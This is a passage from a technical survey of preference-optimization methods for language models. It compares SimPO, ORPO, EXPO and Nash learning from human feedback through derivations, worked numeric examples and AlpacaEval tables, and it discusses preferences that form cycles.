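SimPO scores a response by its average log-probability because this resembles the score that guides text generation, where no reference policy is present. RRHF and PRO, a related method that Liu and colleagues describe, had already used average log-probabilities. Dropping the reference model cut SimPO's running time by about 20% and its memory use by about 10%, compared with a standard DPO implementation.

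SimPO without the averaging or the margin γ has a derivation like DPO's. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, replace RLHF's KL penalty with CPL's bonus for randomness, β times the policy's entropy. The same derivation then gives a response's reward as β log π, up to a constant for each prompt. They prove that every equivalence class of rewards contains exactly one of the form β log π. They state that the averaging and the margin don't follow from this derivation.

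Averaging log-probabilities over tokens still matters a great deal in practice. On AlpacaEval 2, a Mistral 7B model trained with SimPO had a length-corrected win rate of 21.5%. The rate was 16.8% without the margin and 11.9% without averaging, which is below DPO's 15.1%. The model trained without averaging wrote long, repetitive text. A sum of log-probabilities falls with every added token, so when the preferred response is longer, training has to inflate the probabilities of long text to score it higher.

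### What SimPO gives up

A policy trained with DPO is always the best policy for its own implicit reward under the KL penalty, but SimPO's policy lacks this property. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, the single token "Yes" with probability 60% and a ten-token sentence with probability 40%. Their average probabilities per token are 0.60 and 0.91, so with β = 1 SimPO scores them −0.51 and −0.09. The best policy for these scores under the entropy bonus has probabilities in the ratio 0.60 to 0.91, which gives "Yes" 40% and the sentence 60%. A KL penalty toward a reference policy that gives both responses equal probability has the same result.

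An unusual objective, which gives each response a bonus of −(β/|y|) log π(y), comes closer to matching SimPO. Under this objective, the policy is optimal for a reward that exceeds SimPO's score by β/|y|, which is only 0.01 when β = 2 and the response has 200 tokens. But the objective has no reference policy, and it weakens the bonus for longer responses.

The margin also changes the meaning of the scores. Meng and colleagues add γ to the Bradley–Terry formula, but its outputs are then no longer win rates. With γ = 1 and two equal scores, each response would have a 27% chance of winning, so the two chances add up to 54% instead of 100%. If people prefer one response 73% of the time, the score gap that minimizes SimPO's loss at this margin is 1.64, whereas the Bradley–Terry gap is 1. In their tests, increasing the margin kept raising the share of new pairs that the score ranked correctly, but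 the quality of the model's answers first rose and then fell.

Nothing in SimPO's loss keeps the policy close to the starting model. Meng and colleagues rely on a small learning rate and varied data to limit the change, and warn that a model could in principle reach a low loss while its text degenerates. Çağatan and Akgün trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with SimPO on summaries of Reddit posts. The model over-optimized at every margin they tried when they used a learning rate that suits DPO, but did well at a fifth of that rate.

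They also ran reinforcement learning with an explicit reward model, using either a KL penalty or the length-weighted entropy bonus. With the bonus, the 2.8-billion-parameter model never beat its starting point, even at low learning rates, whereas the KL penalty worked at a higher one. The KL penalty grows as the policy drifts away, but the entropy bonus can reward further drift. They ran each setting only once and didn't use SimPO's loss, so these results are indirect evidence about it. The SimPO runs are better evidence that a low learning rate has to partly substitute for the reference policy.

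### ORPO: odds instead of probabilities

Fine-tuning on winning responses can also make losing ones more likely. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, observed this when they fine-tuned a small model on only the winners in Anthropic's dialogues. Their method, odds ratio preference optimization, therefore adds a comparison to the fine-tuning loss:

loss = −log p(y_w) − λ log σ(s(y_w) − s(y_l)), where s(y) = log(p(y)/(1 − p(y))).

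For the worked pair with λ = 0.1, the first term is 1.00 and the second is 0.06, so most of the loss comes from the fine-tuning term. ORPO combines fine-tuning and preference training in one stage. *RainbowPO* (2024) points out that ORPO resembles contrastive preference optimization (CPO), which also adds a fine-tuning term but compares plain log-probabilities.

ORPO computes the odds from p, which is an average per token and not the probability of the whole response. Odds of k therefore don't mean that the model is k times more likely to produce the response than not, although Hong and colleagues describe them that way. The winning response in the worked pair has odds of 0.58, but the policy would write it only about once in 500 million attempts.

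The log-odds rise with p, so ORPO ranks responses in the same order as SimPO's score but spaces them differently. Raising p from 0.30 to 0.37 adds about 0.3 to ORPO's score, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.97 adds about 1.3. Hong and colleagues chose odds because they expected a ratio of probabilities to suppress losing responses too strongly during fine-tuning. They based this choice on training stability and didn't derive the score from a model of how people choose.

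Meng and colleagues compared these methods from the same starting models. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Method | Mistral 7B, base | Mistral 7B, instruct | Llama 3 8B, base | Llama 3 8B, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.4% | 17.1% | 6.2% | 26.0% |
| SLiC | 10.9% | 24.1% | 12.3% | 26.9% |
| ORPO | 14.7% | 24.5% | 12.2% | 28.5% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% | 18.2% | 40.3% |
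| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% | 22.0% | 44.7% |

SimPO's lead is consistent, but DPO beat the other two reference-free methods in every column, so removing the reference policy is unlikely to explain that lead. For the instruct models, SimPO needed no new reward model, but its labels came from an existing scoring model, PairRM, which chose the winner and loser from five responses to each prompt.

### A family of losses and its limits

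*Explicit Preference Optimization* groups DPO, IPO and others into one family. Each member minimizes the average of

ψ(m(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − m(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l))),

where m is an increasing function and ψ has a single valley, or only rises or only falls. For DPO, m is the logarithm and ψ(g) is −log σ(βg). IPO keeps the logarithm and uses a squared error. SLiC's margin fits too, if it applies to log(π/π_ref) instead of log π. Every member fits one number per response, m(π/π_ref). SimPO lies outside the family because it has no reference policy.

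Theorem 3.1 concerns a reference policy that is already ideal on some prompts (the good ones) and poor on others (the bad ones). It assumes one pair of responses per prompt, and at least one good prompt and one bad prompt with the same win rate, strictly between 0% and 100%. Any loss in the family that improves the policy on the bad prompts must also move the policy away from the ideal on good ones.

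The proof uses the fact that the loss on a pair depends only on its win rate and on the difference between the two m-values, which is zero when the policy equals the reference. The same difference therefore minimizes the loss for any two prompts with the same win rate. Improving the policy on the bad prompt requires a nonzero difference, so the policy must also differ from the reference on the good prompt.

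Suppose that 73% of people prefer y on each prompt, and that the ideal policy gives y 73% of the time. The reference policy also gives y 73% of the time on one prompt, but only 50% of the time on the other.

| Policy | Share of y, good prompt | Share of y, bad prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 73% | 50% |
| DPO, β = 1 | 88% | 73% |
| IPO, β = 1 | 77% | 56% |
| EXPO, β = 1 | 73% | 62% |
| EXPO, β = 0.1 | 73% | 71% |

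DPO multiplies the odds of y by 2.7 on both prompts, which repairs the bad one and overshoots on the good one.

The theorem is sound, but whether 88% is worse depends on the definition of "ideal". RLHF with the true reward would also reach 88%, since it has the same optimum as DPO, so the complaint is about the objective, not DPO's rewriting of it. If 73% of users prefer y, always giving y suits 73% of them, while giving it 73% of the time suits only 61%. Matching the win rates makes more sense when variety has value in itself, as the paper argues it does when people like two responses almost equally.

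Under Theorem 3.6, no loss in the family can move from this ideal policy to the reference policy as β goes from zero to infinity. As β approaches zero, the policy still depends on the reference if the best difference stays finite, and always gives a single response if it becomes infinite.

### EXPO's two losses

EXPO, short for explicit preference optimization, starts from the ideal policy π*, which it defines by

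P(y beats y') = π*(y)/(π*(y) + π*(y')).

The first version of the loss has two terms:

average of log(1 + π(y_l)/π(y_w)) + β · KL(π_ref ‖ π).

The first term is lowest when the policy's own ratios match people's win rates. The penalty reverses the order of the two policies in RLHF's KL term, so a developer can estimate the penalty using responses from the reference policy, without sampling from the policy being trained.

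With only two responses, the best policy gives y the probability (q + βπ_ref(y))/(1 + β), a weighted average of its win rate q and its reference probability. When these two are equal, as on the good prompt, the best policy keeps the reference probability.

This penalty also helps with one-sided labels. If y always wins and the reference policy is even, the best policy produces y 75% of the time with β = 1 and 55% with β = 10, so β still has an effect. In the earlier example, EXPO with β = 1 gives the winner W 62%, the loser L 18% and the uncompared response U 20%. U keeps its reference probability because the penalty also covers responses that nobody compared.

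The second version uses a squared error. Let P_π(y, y') be π(y)/(π(y) + π(y')), and define P_ref in the same way. The aim is to bring P_π close to

β · P_ref + (1 − β) · (true win rate),

where β now lies between 0 and 1. The true win rate is unknown, so the loss puts 1 in its place for the recorded winner:

[P_π(y_w, y_l) − β · P_ref(y_w, y_l) − (1 − β)]².

This works because a squared error is lowest at the average of its targets, and the labels for a pair average out to its win rate. The gradient from a randomly drawn label is therefore correct on average. With β = 0.2, a reference model that favors neither response and a win rate of 73%, the best value of P_π is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.73, or 68%. EXPO's errors cancel within each pair, however the developer chose the responses, while IPO's substitution relies on errors cancelling across many different pairs.

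With three or more responses, the blended targets may not fit any single policy, and training then reaches a compromise between them. The squared version also has no term for responses outside the compared pairs, so it lacks the first version's protection for U.

### Is there really no implicit reward?

The first term of EXPO's loss can be written as

log(1 + π(y_l)/π(y_w)) = −log σ(log π(y_w) − log π(y_l)).

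This is the Bradley–Terry loss with log π as the reward. It is also the simple loss that Çağatan and Akgün derive from an entropy bonus, and it matches CPL's loss when β = 1 and the action is a whole response. EXPO's loss is not derived from RLHF, but training still fits a scalar to the comparisons.

The definition of the ideal policy depends on the same assumption. The paper's appendix obtains π* by dividing exp(r) by its sum over all responses, where r is a Bradley–Terry reward, so log π* equals r up to a constant. No such policy exists for the opening section's example, where the win rates are 73%, 73% and 60%. As β approaches zero, EXPO's first version would give A, B and C probabilities of about 49%, 31% and 20%, which imply the same wrong win rates as the best Bradley–Terry fit.

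Matching win rates is also a questionable goal when a prompt has many possible responses. Suppose one good answer beats each of 1,000 poor answers 90% of the time. The "ideal" policy then makes each poor answer one ninth as likely as the good one, so it gives the good answer less than 1% of the time. RLHF avoids this if the reference policy already makes the poor answers rare. EXPO therefore needs its reference policy to keep poor answers rare, not just to ease the start of training, and a very small β would be risky.

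In tests with three responses, EXPO recovered a target policy that gave them probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and it preserved a good reference policy, as designed. With Pythia 2.8B, the paper reports that both versions of EXPO beat DPO and IPO on Anthropic's dialogues and on film reviews, with GPT-4 as the judge. On the dialogues, EXPO's answers were also slightly more varied than DPO's.

With Llama-3-8B, the squared version had a length-corrected win rate of 20.3% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 16.7% for DPO, but the uncorrected rate was 14.6% for both. SimPO scored 22.0% in Meng and colleagues' table with the same starting model, but the batch size and benchmark version differed, so a direct comparison is unreliable. EXPO looks competitive, but these results don't isolate the benefit of preserving good policies, and they can't show that a method does without a reward.

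### SLiC, SimPO, ORPO, EXPO and the three questions

1. **Does the developer train a separate reward model?** No, although SLiC has versions that use a reward model or a pairwise ranker to label new responses.
2. **Does training fit one number per response?** Yes. The number is log π for SLiC and EXPO, β log π/|y| for SimPO, and the log-odds of p for ORPO.
3. **Do the guarantees assume that people's choices come from such numbers?** EXPO's guarantees do, through the definition of π*. Çağatan and Akgün's derivation does too, but it covers only SimPO without averaging or a margin. SLiC and ORPO don't rest on a model of choice, and neither comes with a guarantee of recovering people's win rates.

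## When no scalar fits the preferences: majority winners, cycles and Nash methods

Every method so far fits one number to each response, even when no numbers can reproduce people's choices. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60%, and B beats C 95%. This could easily happen if C is nearly the same as B but contains an obvious mistake, and A is in a different style that 60% of people prefer.

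According to Pukdee and colleagues, Bradley–Terry scores exist exactly when each response y can be assigned a positive number h(y) such that the odds of y beating y' equal h(y)/h(y'). The score is then log h(y). In the example, the odds are 1.5 for A over B and 19 for B over C, so A would have to beat C with odds of 28.5, or 97% of the time. The true odds are 1.5, so no Bradley–Terry scores fit these preferences.

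The ranking A, B, C still agrees with the majority on every pair. A is a *majority winner* (or Condorcet winner), a response that beats every other more than half the time.

### Why DPO and IPO put B first

When no scores fit the preferences exactly, the best-fitting scores still predict the correct total number of wins for each response. Suppose y beats y' with probability p, and the fitted scores predict q. If we raise the score of y slightly, the loss on that pair changes at a rate of q − p. At the minimum, these rates sum to zero over all the comparisons involving y, so the predicted and actual totals are equal, even if the prediction for every pair is wrong. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, prove this for reward models, and Chen, He and colleagues prove it for DPO.

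If people compare all three pairs equally often, the best scores are about 0 for A, 0.22 for B and −1.13 for C.

| Pair | True win rate | Fitted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 60% | 44% |
| A beats C | 60% | 76% |
| B beats C | 95% | 79% |

DPO and IPO both rank responses by average win rate, as the section on IPO noted. In both columns, A's two win rates add up to 120% and B's to 135%. If a response's match against itself counts as half a win, the averages are 0.57 for A, 0.62 for B and 0.32 for C.

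With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, DPO makes B about 9 times as likely as A, and IPO makes it 1.65 times as likely. Both put B first, although most people prefer A to B.

A scalar could have ranked A first. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 would match 72% of people's choices, against 65% for the fitted scores. Minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't produce these scores because the loss measures errors in the predicted win rates, not in the ranking.

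B's lead also depends on how often C appears in the data. If both responses in each comparison come from the same distribution, A's average win rate exceeds B's by 0.1 − 0.45c, where c is C's share of that distribution. A therefore comes first under both methods if C makes up less than 22% of the responses. A developer could reverse the ranking by adding or removing copies of a bad answer, even if people's opinions of A and B stayed the same.

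Chen, He and colleagues prove that no fixed comparison distribution makes IPO rank the majority winner first for all possible preferences. Whenever a majority winner exists, some distribution does this, but choosing it requires knowing something about the preferences in advance. They also prove that DPO's optimum is the same for every comparison distribution only if the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Otherwise the optimum depends on the distribution, and collecting more data of the same kind won't change that.

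### Cycles

Sometimes there is no majority winner. Munos and colleagues give an example with three people ranking three responses. The first ranks them C, A, B, the second B, C, A, and the third A, B, C. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the group's preferences form a cycle even though each person's ranking is consistent.

As in the earlier examples of cycles, equal numbers of comparisons give every response the same score, so DPO and IPO both return the reference policy, whatever β is. This seems reasonable if the reference policy spreads its answers evenly. But if it always answers A, two thirds of people would prefer a policy that always answers C, and neither method corrects this.

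Uneven sampling creates a ranking where there is none. In a stronger cycle, each response might beat the next 90% of the time. If A, B and C make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the responses in the data, their average win rates are 0.54, 0.38 and 0.58. C ranks first because it usually beats A, the most common opponent.

Cycles can make repeated training unstable. If a developer collects new comparisons of the latest model's responses in each round, the model moves toward C, then toward B, which beats C, then toward A. Chen, He and colleagues prove that IPO with a fixed, uniform reference policy never settles near the even split if β is small enough, below about 0.23 for the 90% cycle. They also ran the calculation on 118 cyclic sets of win rates derived from the HelpSteer ratings, and the oscillations generally grew as β fell or the reference policy followed the current model more closely. They had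 produced these cycles by comparing each pair on an attribute chosen at random for that pair, such as helpfulness, so the 118 cases don't show how often real judgments form cycles.

### Azar and colleagues' four responses

In the test by Azar and colleagues mentioned in the section on IPO, DPO and IPO favored different responses, although their exact optima should agree if people compared all pairs equally often. The table shows how often each row's response beats each column's.

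| | y1 | y2 | y3 | y4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 50% | 99% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| y2 | 1% | 50% | 75% | 25% | 38% |
| y3 | 75% | 25% | 50% | 25% | 44% |
| y4 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 50% | 69% |

The first three responses form a cycle, and y4 beats them all. IPO chose y4, while DPO chose y1, supposedly because of its 99% win rate against y2.

This explanation can't be right if every pair is compared equally often. DPO's exact optimum then depends only on each response's total wins, so raising a win rate from 75% to 99% helps y1 no more than raising it from 51% to 75%. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores put y4 ahead of y1 by about 0.85. With β = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, DPO's optimum would make y4 nearly 5,000 times as likely as y1. Averaging the log-odds, as in the paper's general objective, also favors y4, which scores 0.82 to y1's 0.60.

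Unequal sampling could explain the result. If both responses come from one distribution, y1 has the highest average only if y2 makes up more than 51% of that distribution. DPO would also favor y1 if comparisons between y1 and y2 vastly outnumbered all others. Chance in a very small dataset could also explain the result, but this is less likely. With one comparison per pair, y4 would win all three of its comparisons 42% of the time and y1 only 6%. Azar and colleagues don't state how they sampled the comparisons for this test, so the discrepancy remains unexplained. Their broader point, that IPO stays closer to the reference policy, doesn't depend on it.

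### Scoring pairs instead of responses

An alternative is to train a *preference model*, a network like SLiC's pairwise ranker that takes two responses together as input and outputs the probability that the first beats the second. It can represent any win rates, including those in the A, B, C example.

A preference model can also have a structure close to that of a reward model. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes the General Preference Model, whose score for a pair changes sign when the two responses swap places. In a simple version of this idea, each response gets two numbers, (u, v), and the log-odds that y beats y' are

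u(y) · v(y') − v(y) · u(y').

Setting A to (0.14, −0.41), B to (1, 0) and C to (0, 2.94) reproduces all three win rates in the example. We can also fit a three-way cycle by spacing the responses evenly around a circle.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) keeps scalar scores but uses several sets of them. In its model, each comparison follows one of several Bradley–Terry rankings, with some chance of a random answer. A mixture of rankings can produce a cycle, as the three people's rankings did above.

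### A policy that no other beats

A preference model doesn't say which response to give, because its output always depends on the opponent. Munos and colleagues answer this with *Nash learning from human feedback* (NLHF). They imagine a game in which two players each choose a policy, each policy writes a response, and the preference model determines each player's chance of winning. NLHF looks for the policy with the best worst case:

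maximize over π the minimum over π' of P(π beats π').

Here P(π beats π') is the average win rate of responses from π against responses from π'. Both players have the same options and their win probabilities add up to 1, so the minimax theorem guarantees a policy that wins at least half the time against any other. If both players use this policy, neither can gain by switching, so they are at a *Nash equilibrium*.

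The idea is older than language models. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) gives two other names for the solution, the *von Neumann winner* and the *maximal lottery*. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Wang and colleagues were the first to study this objective in RLHF.

In the A, B, C example, the solution is to always answer A, since any policy that sometimes gives B or C loses to it. Adding copies of C to the data wouldn't change this, as long as the preference model stays accurate. In a symmetric cycle, the solution gives each response a third of the time, because any other policy loses to some opponent.

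Munos and colleagues argue that such mixtures represent a divided population better than RLHF does. In a version of their example, 30% of people prefer Q to P, 35% prefer P to R, and 35% prefer R to Q, and everyone is otherwise indifferent. The Nash policy gives P, Q and R with probabilities of 35%, 35% and 30%. RLHF would always give P, because P has slightly more total wins, and a small change in the population would switch it to another response.

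This comparison leaves out the KL penalty, and including it would remove much of the contrast. With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, RLHF would give P only 45% of the time, and that share would change smoothly with the population. The advantage of NLHF is clearer in the A, B, C example, where DPO favors B even with the penalty.

Maximizing average reward and maximizing the chance of winning can favor different policies even when a scalar fits the preferences perfectly. Munos and colleagues consider Bradley–Terry rewards of 0, 0.69 and 2.20. A policy that gives the worst response two thirds of the time and the best one third has an average reward of 0.73. A policy that always gives the middle response averages only 0.69 but wins 50.5% of comparisons with the first. A KL penalty can force a choice between policies like these, and preference data can't show which objective a developer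 should want.

### The score inside the equilibrium

In practice, NLHF includes a KL penalty for each player. Munos and colleagues prove that the game then has exactly one equilibrium, π*. As *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes, economists call this solution a quantal response equilibrium.

Once the opponent's policy is fixed at π*, each response y has a definite chance of winning, P(y beats π*). The player's problem is then RLHF's second step with this chance as the reward, so the usual formula gives

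π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(P(y beats π*)/β) / Z.

The equilibrium policy is therefore optimal for a scalar reward. IPO has the same formula, but replaces π* with a comparison distribution μ that stays fixed during training. In NLHF, the opponents improve with the policy, so the reward changes as well.

The table shows each response's chance of winning against three opponents in the A, B, C example. The second opponent is the equilibrium for β = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy. This equilibrium gives A, B and C with probabilities of about 64%, 31% and 6%.

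| Opponent | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform policy | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Equilibrium, β = 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| Always A | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

B has the highest score against the uniform policy but not against the equilibrium. B and C have equal scores against a policy that always answers A, although B beats C 95% of the time. Each row lists only how well the responses do against one opponent, so no row could serve as a general measure of quality, and none predicts all the win rates between pairs.

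The penalty can also prevent NLHF from favoring A. With a uniform reference policy, A is the most likely response only if β is below about 0.49. At β = 1, the equilibrium gives B a probability of 36.7% and A 35.8%, because the penalty keeps C common enough for B's large advantage over C to matter.

### Reaching the equilibrium

One way to find the equilibrium is *self-play*, in which the model's responses compete against each other. Wei, Guo and colleagues, in *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning*, cite a proof by Calandriello and colleagues that IPO amounts to self-play when it uses fresh comparisons of the current model's responses. Suppose a developer repeats IPO on the example with β = 0.1, keeping the reference policy uniform. The first round gives A 37%, B 60% and C 3%. Because C is now rare, A rises to 69% in the second round, and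 further rounds settle at the equilibrium. In the 90% cycle described above, the same procedure can keep cycling forever.

Munos and colleagues designed the Nash-MD algorithm to avoid this. At each step, the current policy plays against a mixture of itself and the reference policy. They prove that for policies with a separate probability for every response, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the policy after T steps is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)). With β = 0.1, this bound falls to 0.01 after about 80,000 steps. Earlier methods often guarantee only that the average of all past policies converges, and using that average would require storing many copies of a language model.

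For language models, the method is a reinforcement learning loop. The policy generates one response and the mixture generates another, and the preference model predicts the policy's win rate. That win rate, minus the usual penalty, is the reward. NLHF thus replaces RLHF's reward model but keeps reinforcement learning, its most cumbersome step.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) finds the same self-play pattern behind several recent methods. Wei and colleagues extend IPO in another direction, using separate comparisons for quality and cost. They maximize the average win rate for quality while limiting how often the policy's responses are judged costlier. Their guarantees do not assume the Bradley–Terry model.

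### Experiments with general preferences

Munos and colleagues trained models to summarize text and had a larger model, PaLM 2 Large, judge the summaries. The table shows how often three of their models won.

| Opponent during training | Wins against the starting model | Wins against RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 94.3% | 14.8% |
| Current policy (self-play) | 98.3% | 48.9% |
| Mixture, 12.5% weight on the starting model | 98.2% | 59.8% |

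The model in the first row used reinforcement learning instead of IPO's loss to maximize IPO's objective, the average win rate against a fixed opponent. It nearly always beat that opponent but lost badly to RLHF. Learning to beat a weak opponent evidently isn't enough to beat a stronger one, perhaps because a policy has little left to gain once it wins almost every time.

The results are weaker evidence on whether NLHF is better than RLHF. The 59.8% comes from the best of six mixtures, and the mixture with a weight of 25% won only 51.9%. Munos and colleagues didn't tune each method's settings and say they don't aim to show that one method is superior. The reward model and the preference model may also have differed in quality.

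*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) applies the idea without training the policy. A language model writes many responses to a prompt, a preference model compares them in pairs, and the method chooses a response using the equilibrium of the resulting table. With 128 responses per prompt, it scored 68.0%, compared with 64.0% for choosing the response with the highest Bradley–Terry reward. This lead is modest, and it could come from a more accurate preference model rather than from preferences that no scalar fits. In another test, with 64 responses from the small model Qwen3-0.6B, the method scored 50.5%, counting ties as half a win, compared with 41.5% for fine-tuning the same model with Nash-MD. The equilibrium seems useful, but fine-tuning a small model may not reach it.

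### The case for keeping a scalar

Using a scalar adds little to the loss if the preferences nearly fit one. Wills and colleagues prove that the best scores raise the average loss by at most 1/24 of the triangle-curl, if the network can express the scores used in their proof. If the log-odds around a typical triple of responses sum to 0.5 instead of zero, the triangle-curl is 0.25 and the extra loss is at most about 0.01. Random guessing has a loss of 0.69. The scores could still rank a pair wrongly, but only if people are almost evenly split on it or the data seldom include it.

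Scalar scores fit the A, B, C example much worse, with a sum of 2.9. The best scores have an average loss of 0.58 over its three pairs, compared with 0.51 for a perfect preference model. Most preference datasets contain only one comparison per prompt, so they can't be used to determine which case is more typical of real prompts.

Scalars also take less computation. Ranking 128 responses takes 128 scores, while comparing every pair takes 8,128 comparisons. Where answers are simply right or wrong, as in much of mathematics, a scalar captures the preferences fully.

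In the A, B, C example, DPO and IPO favored B because a third of the responses in the data were C, which a good model would rarely write. Collecting new comparisons from the trained model fixed this in the second round of IPO, without a preference model. Better sampling may therefore achieve much of what NLHF offers when there is a majority winner. With strong cycles, however, new comparisons can keep changing the policy unless β is large enough or the opponents include responses from an older model.

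### Nash methods and the three questions

1. **Does the developer train a separate reward model?** NLHF usually trains a separate preference model, which scores pairs of responses. Self-play with IPO trains neither kind of model, but needs a steady supply of new comparisons.
2. **Does training fit one number per response?** The preference model does not. The equilibrium policy does imply a number for each response, P(y beats π*), but this number depends on the policy and isn't meant to predict how any two responses compare.
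3. **Do the guarantees assume that people's choices come from such numbers?** No. The equilibrium exists for any preferences, including cycles.
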